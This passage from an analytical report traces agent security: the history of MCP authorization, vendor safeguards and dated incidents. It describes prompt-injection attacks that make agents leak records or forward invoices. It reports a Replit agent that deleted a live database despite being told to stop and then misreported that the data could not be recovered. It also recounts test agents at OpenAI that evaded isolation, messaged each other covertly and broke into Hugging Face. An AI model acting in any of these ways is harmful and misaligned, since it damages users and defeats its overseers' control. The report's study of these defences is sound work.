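2. The application puts these descriptions into the model's prompt, along with the user's request.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs.
4. The client passes the request to the server, which carries it out and returns a result.
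5. The application adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues.

Steps 2 and 5 both put text from the server in front of the model. A malicious weather server could add to its forecasting tool's description that the model must first read the user's private notes and include them in the request. A legitimate mail server can cause the same harm by returning an email in which a stranger has written similar instructions. The first attack is possible even if the model never uses the tool, because the description is already in the prompt. Embrace The Red's *MCP* argues that prompt injection in effect lets servers control the client. It also notes that MCP, unlike other ways of connecting tools, lets the client discover tools at runtime. A developer who wrote the connector by hand would have read the descriptions at least once, but descriptions discovered at runtime may reach the model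 without any developer having read them.

### Why the first version had no login

The application starts a local server as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it directly. The server already has the user's access to that computer, so requiring a login would protect nothing. Soria Parra made this argument in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP*, a podcast interview from March 2026. If the server needs a password for an outside service, it can read one from the computer's settings.

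Anyone can send requests to a remote server at its web address, and the server may hold data for thousands of customers. It therefore has to establish who is asking and what that person has permitted. Soria Parra said the team had expected remote servers from early on but still had to learn how they should work.

He described the first iteration as local only. That is true of the earliest design, but the November 2024 revision already included a way to reach a server over the web, a method the maintainers replaced in March 2025. People could therefore put a server online before the protocol had rules about who was allowed to use it.

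In the launch specification, the maintainers warned that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and wrote that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before using one. But under the specification's conventions, words such as MUST have their formal meaning only in capitals, and the consent rules are in lower case. The maintainers added that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asked developers to build consent screens and access controls themselves. That sentence was still in the specification a year later, in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

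### Who asked for authorization

Within six weeks of the launch, a developer opened a public GitHub discussion titled *Authentication* because many integrations would need a login and the specification did not provide for one. The developer had already seen an Anthropic employee tweet about work on remote server support, so the request did not prompt that work. A maintainer replied that the team had thought about authentication, but not enough to "bake something into the spec yet".

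Outsiders then contributed much of the thinking. Several recommended OAuth, an established standard that lets an application use a service on someone's behalf without learning their password. The user logs in at an authorization server, which gives the application a token, and the application presents the token to the service. Auth0, a company that sells login systems, offered to help. Someone else promoted their own decentralised identity scheme. One participant, who could not wait for the official version, built a secure gateway for remote servers and reported that it took one person about four hours.

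On 8 January 2025 Soria Parra posted a formal proposal under his GitHub name, dsp-ant (2025), and he merged it three weeks later. An outside reviewer, Jared Hanson, had objected that it confused two roles by having the MCP server both issue and accept tokens. He wanted a separate authorization server to issue them, as is usual in OAuth. Auth0 had made a similar suggestion in the earlier discussion. The maintainers kept the combined design as the main example in the March revision and separated the two roles in June.

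These requests came from developers who wanted to put servers online, and none described an attack. MCP's authorization rules were therefore partly demand-triggered, yet they were available before any documented harm, unlike the safeguards in most of the earlier cases. Anthropic had already planned the rules, so the requests were not the only reason for them. In the Latent Space interview, the creators said that they normally wait for a practical problem before adding anything, but that authorization had been "a bit more top down".

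### Four revisions

The maintainers have kept authorization optional in every revision. They recommend that remote servers using authorization follow the official rules, and that local servers ignore them. The table shows how the rules changed for developers who adopt them.

| Revision | Token audience | Client registration | Issuer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules | No authorization rules | No authorization rules |
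| 26 March 2025 | No explicit rule | Dynamic registration recommended | None |
| 18 June 2025 | Client must name the server it wants; server must check the token is for it | Dynamic registration recommended | None |
| 25 November 2025 | Same | Metadata documents recommended; dynamic registration allowed | None |
| 28 July 2026 | Same | Metadata documents recommended; dynamic registration deprecated | Client must check the issuer if the response names one |

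In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization text introduced OAuth and required clients to prove that the program finishing a login was the one that had started it. It required servers to validate tokens but had no explicit rule about which server a token was meant for. The same revision added labels that let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list. Because the server writes these labels itself, they can help an application that trusts the server but don't protect it if the server is dishonest.

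In June 2025, the protocol added the missing rule, which concerned a token's audience, the service it is meant for. Suppose a company's calendar server and an outsider's weather server accept tokens from the same authorization server. An employee connects to the weather server, and the client sends it a token. If the token doesn't specify an audience, the weather server's owner can use it on the calendar server to read the employee's appointments. Under the June rules, the client has to name the weather server when it requests the token, and the calendar server has to reject any token issued for another service. The maintainers wrote in the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list that the purpose was to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization text acknowledges that the protection still depends on the authorization server, which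 may not support audiences.

The June rules also banned servers from passing a client's token to other services. A new guidance page, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), explained how attackers can get a server to misuse its legitimate access. Parecki (2025), a specialist in OAuth, announced the changes and thanked nine contributors for discussions he called "extremely long". Cloud hosts had an interest too. AWS writes that it helped fill gaps in authentication because the move to remote servers had created the need.

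OAuth usually assumes that a developer has already registered an application with the authorization server and received an ID for it. MCP lets any client connect to any server, so the developer often hasn't registered with the one a client is connecting to. Soria Parra called the result a plug-and-play system, rare on the internet, and said the team had to add to OAuth to make it work. The first solution, dynamic registration, let a client register itself when it connected. In November 2025, the maintainers recommended metadata documents instead, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). With these, the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and the addresses to which logins may return.

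An authorization server now fetches whatever web address an unknown client supplies, which can expose it to server-side request forgery, the type of attack used against Capital One in 2019. The official Model Context Protocol text includes a warning about this but leaves the precautions to whoever runs the authorization server.

The November revision also let a client ask for permissions gradually, so an agent can start with read access to files and request write access only when a task requires it. In the spring, the creators had responded to a request for finer permissions, such as access only to emails to a particular person, by asking for a practical example that the existing rules could not handle.

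**July 2026.** When a client uses many authorization servers, an attacker who runs one of them may trick the client into sending the attacker a one-time login code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the honest server includes its name, called the issuer, in its reply. The client compares that name with the one it recorded at the start and stops if they differ. The Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the release candidate say this defence takes little work and counters an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers, as MCP clients do.

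Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to check the name if it is there, but only encourages authorization servers to send it. If a server omits the name and has never advertised that it would include it, the client proceeds with the login. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, they also now forbid clients to reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.

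The main change in the July revision was the removal of sessions, the continuous connections that had made remote servers hard to run at large scale. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post describes this change as one of the features developers had requested most. Security was not the revision's main purpose, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the overhaul moved critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators. For example, without sessions, a shop's server may give the model a basket number to include in later requests, and the shop's developer must ensure that one customer cannot use another's number.

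### Demonstrations and harm in 2025

Warnings about MCP itself increased in April 2025, less than five months after its launch. Willison published one on 9 April, and Schulz, Martin and colleagues (2025) published another, *MCP*, a day later for the security company HiddenLayer. Over the following months, researchers showed that malicious tool descriptions and planted text could make agents act against their users' interests.

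In one demonstration, the security company General Analysis planted instructions in a customer's support message. When a developer's agent read the message, it copied private records from the company's database to where the attacker could see them. The agent had full access to the database, so it broke no access rule. In a discussion on Hacker News, the vendor promised more documentation, warnings before users connect a model to a database, and a model to detect injected text. It conceded that such guardrails were imperfect and complained that the researchers had not followed its disclosure process. A critic compared the plan to cleaning up a stranger's program and then running it with full trust, which the critic said had never worked.

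Researchers also found ordinary software flaws. One of Anthropic's tools for testing MCP servers accepted commands without checking who had sent them. A popular program for connecting local clients to remote servers let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. That flaw was in the login code, so adding authorization had introduced a new vulnerability.

None of these demonstrations is evidence that a user lost anything, but two other events come closer. In June 2025 the project-management company Asana found that a bug in its MCP server could have shown one customer's data to users at other companies, and it took the server offline to fix it. It is unclear whether anyone misused the data. In September researchers reported that a third-party server for sending email had started secretly copying users' messages to a stranger.

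If exposing data counts as harm, as it did for Amazon's storage buckets, the first harm came in June 2025, three months after authorization became available. The first harm came in September, six months after authorization became available, if someone must have taken data. However, authorization would not have prevented either event. In the June event, Asana's users were entitled to be on the server, but its software failed to keep their data separate. In the September event, the victims had installed the email server themselves and given it permission to send their mail.

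When asked about the email case, Soria Parra called it a classic supply-chain attack, a kind that affects any collection of downloadable software. He recommended that companies keep a list of trusted servers and check the programs they run against it. In the spring of 2025, before the attack, he and Spahr-Summers had said they were thinking a lot about vetting servers but did not yet know how to do it.

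### Adoption and coverage

By the end of July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's four main software development kits nearly half a billion times a month, and the TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion downloads. These figures come from the release post for a revision that still left authorization optional, so use had grown much faster than security requirements.

Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems often fetch the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. Download counts also don't show which rules a server follows. By January 2026, three versions of MCP already mattered for authorization, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026). MCP therefore has several availability dates, but its coverage date is unknown because no published figure shows what share of remote servers requires a login or checks a token's audience. It also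 has no default date for authorization, since a developer can leave authorization out and still follow the specification fully.

The growth softens one criticism, because most developers started using MCP after the audience rule of June 2025. Even at a constant pace, about two-thirds of the downloads between launch and July 2026 would have come after that rule, and the pace was rising. The issuer check, however, came 16 months after the first authorization rules, when many more clients and servers were in use.

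### Whether the protocol had to learn first

Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers argue that a protocol should be minimal because its mistakes are almost permanent. If thousands of programs depend on a feature, removing it breaks them. "Adding is easy. Removing is hard," one of them said in the Latent Space interview. They therefore preferred to let developers experiment and then standardise what worked.

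MCP's history partly supports them. The maintainers added request batching in March 2025 and removed it in June. They recommended dynamic registration in March 2025 and deprecated it 16 months later, but clients and servers may keep using it for some time because the maintainers promise at least a year's notice before removing anything. More elaborate rules at launch would probably have contained more mistakes like these. Some of the necessary standards were also unfinished at launch. The internet's standards body published the method that clients now use to find a server's authorization server in April 2025, and metadata documents were still a draft in July 2026.

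But the argument applies to features better than to restrictions. Maintainers can easily loosen a strict rule later, because every program that obeyed it still works, but tightening a loose rule breaks whatever relied on the looseness. With the issuer check, for example, the maintainers cannot yet make clients reject replies that lack a name, because that would lock people out of authorization servers that don't send one.

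Two of the late rules were also based on methods that the standards body had already published: a way to specify a token's audience, in February 2020, and the issuer check, in March 2022. Both were written for situations like MCP's, where one client connects to many servers whose owners it has no reason to trust. Outside experts had recommended separating authorization servers from MCP servers before the first rules appeared, so that change did not come from experience of attacks either.

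On this evidence, leaving out a login was reasonable for local servers in November 2024, and client registration probably did need a trial period. The audience rule could have been in the March revision, but the three-month delay did little documented damage. It was a small failure, easier to excuse than the handling of the issuer check, and the maintainers corrected it quickly compared with how long the cloud defaults took to change.

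The consent rules are harder to judge. A protocol governs only the messages between programs, so the maintainers were right that MCP could not by itself make an application ask its user anything. Compulsory prompts can also fail because people approve them without reading them. Even so, the maintainers could have written the consent rules as formal requirements and published tests for them when only a handful of applications used MCP. Since 2026 they have required a matching test before they finalise a new standard, but they left each developer to decide how much to ask the user. Companies later began selling gateways and other controls to fill the gap.

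### What authorization cannot stop

Even with every rule of July 2026 in force, an agent can leak company data by obeying an instruction in an email. For example, an employee might connect an agent to the company's mail server, log in and allow it to read and send messages. The token is genuine and intended for that server, and the client has checked who issued it. A supplier's email then arrives with a sentence telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the agent complies, the server receives a valid request from an authorized client and sends the invoices.

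Authorization establishes who may use a tool, but the server cannot determine whether a call originated with the employee's request or the email's text, because both reached the model in the same prompt. Soria Parra himself described injected text as a problem inherent in language models, and said that MCP "amplifies" it by connecting them to more outside sources. His defence is fair about the cause but less reassuring about the timing, because Greshake and colleagues had described almost exactly this attack on email assistants before anyone started work on MCP.

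Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that may only read mail cannot forward an invoice through the mail server, and the gradual permissions introduced in November 2025 make it easier to start with narrow access. But the agent may also have a server that can post to a website, and an email can contain instructions to read mail through the first server and publish it through the second. Each server receives only its own request, which is within its permissions, so neither can detect the combination.

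The application does see it, because it runs all the clients. Soria Parra said that working groups were considering stricter rules for sensitive fields, which would prevent an application from connecting to any other server while it uses one with health records. Such a rule would block this route even when malicious text goes undetected. It would also prevent much of what people install MCP to do, since a clinic has limited use for an agent that can read a patient's records but can't open the clinic's calendar.

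## Agent platforms and their roadmaps in 2025 and 2026

Under MCP, most decisions about an agent's access fall to the application that runs it. Those applications come from agent platforms, which range from ChatGPT's agent mode to business software that lets a sales team build an agent by filling in a form. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents in their index launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Platform vendors therefore had the same opportunity Google had with Chrome in 2008 to build protections into the first release.

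### What developers documented by the end of 2025

The index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues used websites, manuals, published papers and demonstrations to record 45 facts about each agent, including eight about safety, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

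Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. Enterprise platforms, the type of agent businesses use to automate work such as customer support, had the largest share of gaps.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

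Nine agents, most of them coding tools or browser agents, had a documented sandbox or virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one). Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms offered guardrails that customers could configure, but their documentation described no containment. A guardrail, such as a filter for malicious text, works only if it recognises the bad instruction, while containment limits the damage when it doesn't.

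Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. For four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, the researchers found no documented stop control, although these agents can work without supervision. On some enterprise platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

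A product with an empty entry may still have the protection. Its developer may describe the sandbox only to customers under contract, or withhold the details to keep them from attackers. The index also leaves out the underlying model's protections, so it doesn't count Anthropic's weapons classifiers when it assesses a start-up's agent built on Claude. Some products are also limited by their purpose. HubSpot's agents work mainly with a customer's own database and internal tools, which Staufer and colleagues call a natural sandbox.

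There are therefore at least nine sandboxes, if the documentation is accurate, which the researchers did not test. Missing documentation matters most when users have to turn the sandbox on themselves, because almost none of them will find the setting. A sandbox that is always on protects users even if it is undocumented.

### Microsoft, from identity to emergency stops

The index shows what existed on one day. Vendors' announcements add dates, and Microsoft's are the most detailed.

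Microsoft started with agent identity. Entra Agent ID, which it first previewed in May 2025, gives each agent its own entry in the directory that companies use to manage staff logins. If an agent uses an employee's login instead, the logs don't show which of them acted, and an administrator can't block the agent without also blocking the employee. In ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features*, a Microsoft executive said that controls released alongside a later preview would let employees "experiment with new AI tools safely".

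In November 2025 Microsoft announced Agent 365, a dashboard for all of a company's agents. According to Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025), administrators could quarantine an unsanctioned agent to hide it from users and stop it from connecting to other agents. The dashboard could not yet list shadow agents, which employees install without telling anyone, but Microsoft said this feature was "coming soon".

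Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365 on 1 May, but parts of it were unfinished. The release fully supported agents that act for a user or work in the background, while support for agents that take part in a team's work remained in preview. Administrators could list agents that ran on AWS and Google Cloud but could not yet start, stop or delete them, which Microsoft said would be possible "soon". Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) had already marked the capabilities that would still be in preview on launch day.

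In October 2026 Microsoft announced controls that reduce an agent's access as its behaviour becomes more suspicious. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes how they work:

1. Microsoft's security tools combine signals about the agent's identity, device, cloud use and network traffic into a risk score.
2. The score rises if the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended.
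3. The agent may first lose the ability to change anything, while keeping the ability to read.
4. The system can hold the agent's more consequential actions until a person approves them.
5. At the top of the scale, the system isolates the agent or stops it.

A separate feature grants an agent only the access it needs for a single task, withdraws that access when the task ends, and never gives the agent more authority than the person it works for has. Microsoft also introduced Guardian Agents, which investigate changes in other agents' scores and can autonomously contain those agents. They belong to Project Perception, a security system that entered public preview on 3 August, according to the schedule in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI Era Threats* (2026).

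The permission limits are probably the most dependable part of this design, because they hold even if nobody notices an attack. A risk score works only if the attack looks unusual. Suppose an agent emails invoices to suppliers all day, and a malicious message tells it to send ten of them to one more address. The agent's behaviour may hardly change, or its score may rise only after it has sent the invoices. An attacker may also be able to mislead a Guardian Agent by planting text in the evidence it reads.

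Microsoft's stated reason is a general risk rather than any particular incident. In an essay quoted in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that a model need not be malicious to be dangerous, because anything capable enough may err or fall under an attacker's control once it can reach important systems. The essay came after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, but the identity work had begun more than a year earlier.

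In a guide to its November conference, Microsoft (2026) wrote that questions, challenges and ideas from customers and partners had guided Agent 365 and what the company was building next. It did not say there whether any of them had suffered harm. A company may ask how many agents it has because it is worried, so some of these requests could have come before any harm.

At that conference, Microsoft (2026) moved the risk score into preview and reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. Some of those agents may be idle, but customers had still deployed agents on a very large scale while Microsoft was testing the control meant to stop the ones that misbehave.

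### AWS, OpenAI, Google and Salesforce

AWS built several protections into the first version of its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. In July, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025) already listed identity, a sandbox for running code, a cloud-hosted browser and a live view of what each agent was doing. AWS released the platform on 13 October.

AgentCore Policy, which applies rules to agents' tool calls, entered preview on 2 December 2025 and reached general release on 3 March 2026, less than five months after the platform itself. A customer writes a rule in ordinary English, such as one that lets a support agent issue refunds of up to $100. The software translates the rule into Cedar, AWS's permissions language, and the customer attaches it to a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks every tool call against the rules before letting it through.

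Because these checks run outside the agent's code, an attacker can't remove the $100 limit by persuading the model to ignore it. The attacker could still get the agent to issue many $99 refunds unless another rule prevents that. The protection also depends on somebody writing the right rules and sending all the agent's tool calls through the gateway.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) presents the feature as a way to give teams the confidence to turn prototypes into working products. This implies that AWS expected a lack of controls to hold back sales, which gives a vendor a commercial reason to add them before any harm occurs. Customers who want to deploy agents but don't yet trust them may be a better source of early requests than customers who have already deployed them.

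OpenAI's consumer product, ChatGPT agent, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Users get these protections without configuring anything. AgentKit, which OpenAI sells to developers who build their own agents, came with guardrails as optional modules. Staufer and colleagues found the same division across the industry, with developers of consumer agents more often building protections in and platforms for building agents leaving them to the customer.

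Google described its protections for Chrome's agent in December 2025, the month before it released a feature that browses on the user's behalf. It named indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to such browsers. A second model reviews each action the agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions in the page's text can't reach it directly. Google also restricted which websites the agent can read from or act on during a task, extending the idea behind Site Isolation. This looks like anticipatory work, although researchers had already demonstrated attacks on rival products.

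Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, had some basic controls by late 2024. Salesforce's roadmap, *Build and Govern Your Agentforce*, lists released logging products and a released tool that lets customers decide what data an agent can see and what actions it can take. The roadmap also mentions "sandboxes", but these are copies of a customer's system for testing changes and don't contain an agent once it is running. Salesforce published the roadmap on the site where customers propose features, and ended it with a request for feedback.

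The table lists examples of each protection. It is not complete, so a vendor may have a protection that does not appear.

| Protection | Vendor and product | Status | Cost or default | Vendor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Preview May 2025; extension to rivals' agents in preview November 2026 | Access policies for agents require a paid licence | Fewer unmanaged identities |
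| Identity | AWS AgentCore Identity | Preview July 2025; released October 2025 | Customer configures it | Secure access to tools and data |
| Identity | OpenAI ChatGPT agent, signed requests | Released July 2025 | On by default | Websites can verify the agent |
| Tool permissions | Microsoft access controls based on risk | Announced October 2026 | Paid licence | Capable systems can err or be compromised |
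| Tool permissions | AWS AgentCore Policy | Preview December 2025; released March 2026 | Off until the customer attaches a policy | Confidence to deploy agents |
| Tool permissions | Google Chrome's agent | Announced December 2025; released January 2026 | On by default | Indirect prompt injection |
| Tool permissions | Salesforce Agent Builder | Released by late 2024 | Customer configures it | Customer trust |
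| Sandboxing | Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents | Preview May 2026, US only | Customer sets it up | A managed place for agents to work |
| Sandboxing | AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | Preview July 2025; released October 2025 | Part of a tool that the customer chooses | Safe execution of code |
| Sandboxing | OpenAI ChatGPT agent | Released July 2025 | On by default | Limits the damage from mistakes and attacks |
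| Logging | Microsoft Agent 365 | Released May 2026 | $15 per user per month | Companies can't govern what they can't see |
| Logging | AWS AgentCore Observability | Preview July 2025; released October 2025 | Customer configures it | Visibility of agents at work |
| Logging | Salesforce Event Monitoring | Released by late 2024 | Customer configures it | Security and compliance |
| Emergency stop | Microsoft, quarantine of unsanctioned agents | Announced November 2025 | Administrator applies it | Control over unapproved agents |
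| Emergency stop | Microsoft, stop button for agents on AWS and Google Cloud | Promised "soon" in May 2026 | Not stated | Control across platforms |

The protections that are on by default are in ChatGPT agent and Chrome, where one company both builds the agent and decides what it may do. A vendor that sells tools for building agents knows less about what each agent should be allowed to do. AWS, for example, can't tell whether a $5,000 refund is a mistake or routine for a furniture shop. It could still block every tool until the customer had written a rule for it. Customers would find that irritating, but in a new product it would break few existing agents.

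### Paying for control

Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, or includes it in its E7 subscription. The licence covers each person who manages agents or uses them for work. A firm with 300 such people would pay $54,000 a year for Agent 365 alone. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) tied two further protections to the same licences, with rollout starting in July.

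Small organisations may therefore have to wait longer than large ones. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), the October controls require either E7, at $99 per user per month, or Agent 365 with a particular version of Microsoft's security software. Digital Matters also cites a report by the news site GeekWire that the controls were in private preview, and expects that most small non-profits will not have them in 2026. Cheaper business subscriptions include the basic list of agents.

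Microsoft can reasonably charge for some of this. Its discovery tools can find 60 types of agent on staff computers, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and it has no obvious duty to supervise its rivals' products for free. Charging separately also means that customers who use no agents don't have to pay for the tools. The case for charging is weaker for Microsoft's own agents, because the company then sells both the product that creates the danger and the tools to control it. Microsoft was in a similar position before the 2023 intrusion, when it supplied certain email logs only to premium customers.

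A safer default can cost the customer nothing. One example is the keys to Microsoft's Foundry service, which lets programs use AI models hosted on Azure. Foundry automatically creates long-lived keys, which are long passwords that a program sends with each request. In November 2026, Datadog reported that 97% of Azure organisations in its sample had left that setting unchanged. A thief who copies a key can use the models at the customer's expense or sell access to others. The alternative is a short-lived credential that the cloud host issues to a particular program, as AWS's metadata service does.

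The 97% figure is better evidence of how rarely customers change a default, as with AWS's metadata service, than of how many organisations use the keys. Some may never have looked at them, and a key that nobody has copied into a program is harder to steal. Datadog measured use on other hosts, and found that nearly half of the organisations on Google's Gemini used its long-lived keys, compared with 17% of those on Amazon's Bedrock.

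Microsoft could create keys for new Foundry resources only when developers request them. That would break some set-up scripts and tutorials but would not affect existing programs. The company understands the danger, because in the same month it previewed a way to connect Agent 365 to other platforms without storing long-lived keys.

### Four cases with dates

The roadmaps rarely connect a protection to a particular harm. The connection is clear in two cases from 2025 and 2026, because the vendor acted after something went wrong. In two others, the vendor acted before any documented harm to its users.

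| Date | Replit, separate databases | OpenClaw, compulsory login | ChatGPT agent, signed requests | Claude for Chrome, limited preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Long before 2025 | Long before 2026 | Long before 2025 | February 2023 |
| First harm | July 2025 | January 2026 (exposure, theft unproven) | None clearly documented | None documented during the preview |
| Availability | July 2025 (days) | January 2026 (days) | July 2025 | August 2025, for 1,000 users |
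| Default | Rollout began July 2025 | January 2026, in new versions | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| Coverage | Not documented | Not documented | July 2025, for the agent's own requests | August 2025, for users of the preview |

**Replit.** In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs applications from written instructions. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did so with Replit's existing rollback feature.

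Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. He said his engineers had worked over the weekend and begun rolling out automatic separation of development databases from those used by live applications. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

Measured the usual way, Replit's lag was a few days, among the shortest in these cases. But software teams had kept test data and live data apart for decades, because people, like AI agents, delete things by mistake. If Replit could start releasing the protection after a weekend's work, it could probably have built it earlier, unless its engineers had already done most of the work. The lag may also seem short partly because Lemkin has a large online following, since a less prominent customer's earlier loss could have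 gone unrecorded.

**OpenClaw** is a free agent that people install on their own computers and command through messaging apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 under a different name, and it became very popular in late January 2026. Researchers soon found hundreds of its control panels open to the internet, some of them without a password, so a stranger could read the owner's access keys and messages. The software trusted any connection that appeared to come from the same computer, and a common way of putting it online made outside connections look local.

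At the end of January, the project released a version that no longer let owners run the control server without a login. By then, attackers were also uploading malicious add-ons, called skills, to the project's public library, and some of them stole passwords. On 7 February, the project announced that it would scan skills for malware.

Both responses were fast, especially for a project that one person had started a few months earlier. But Steinberger could not update other people's computers, and scans in February still found tens of thousands of installations reachable from the internet, although some required a login. In May 2026, about three months after the first exposures, Microsoft began letting customers in its early-access programme find OpenClaw on staff computers and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft's control may have been more useful to these companies than the original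 fix, because an administrator could apply it to every machine.

**ChatGPT agent.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, in the same week as Replit's accident. Websites usually can't verify what kind of program is visiting them, because any program can copy the label that a browser sends. OpenAI's agent digitally signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

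At the end of 2025, ChatGPT agent was the only agent in the index that signed its requests. Six of the 30 agents labelled their requests like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. By then, Amazon had sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. OpenAI's signatures were available before that lawsuit, but site owners had been complaining about unidentified AI crawlers for some time. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because websites may block an agent they can't recognise. The signature shows a website who sent a request but doesn't stop the agent from making a harmful one.

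On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms. It limited the release to 1,000 paying subscribers, citing its own test results. In 123 tests covering 29 kinds of attack, malicious text on web pages or in emails took control of the agent 23.6% of the time without added defences. In one test, an email that claimed to come from a security team got the agent to delete the user's messages.

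Anthropic's defences reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%. The extension asked the user before buying, publishing or sharing personal data, and the company blocked it from some kinds of website, such as financial services. Against four attacks specific to browsers, including instructions hidden in a page's code, the defences reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

An attack success rate of 11.2% is still high for a program that can read a user's email. If each attack succeeded independently at that rate, a user who encountered ten would have about a 70% chance of falling victim at least once. Real attackers would also repeat whatever worked. Anthropic could have waited for a lower rate, but it said it wanted to learn from real browsing which attacks its tests had missed. A preview let it do this while limiting the risk to 1,000 people, all of whom it had warned.

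In November Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model with stronger defences, and it opened the extension to everyone on its most expensive consumer plan. That test used a different attacker, so comparing the two rates does not show how much the defences improved. At a 1% success rate, at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed about 10% of the time.

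Perplexity's Comet carried out tasks without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent used, and security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into it in 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, although Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection. They list no theft from a Comet user either. The absence of documented harm is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's caution prevented any, but Anthropic's users at least had a published number to help them judge the risk.

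## The incidents of 2026 and what vendors, courts and lawmakers did next

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure a model's full ability, developers often switch off the classifiers that stop ordinary customers from using it to hack. They then protect everyone else mainly by isolating the test from the internet. The break-ins count as harm because the organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests.

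### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running a hard hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, mainly a research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. Many were stuck on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and some searched other companies' systems for answers.

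The earliest intrusion that OpenAI describes took place on 9 July, when the agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a legal complaint alleging that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, some internal data and several service credentials, but had not tampered with its public models.

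OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

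OpenAI had a good reason to leave some protections off, because a classifier that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts a person, although monitoring uses computing power. As with Snowflake's second login step, a working safeguard existed before the harm but was not turned on where it was needed.

OpenAI also missed warnings from its own staff. In late May, about six weeks before the first intrusion, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand what this meant. They blocked the known route, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Fixing individual flaws had delayed the agents by a few days at most, a weakness of this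 approach that Anderson described in 2001.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but had only six days at OpenAI's offices. One of their main findings, summarised by Greenblatt (2026), is that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that outside investigators need to run the models themselves and interview staff.

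Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and responded within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that by 16 July the company had closed the routes the agents used, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

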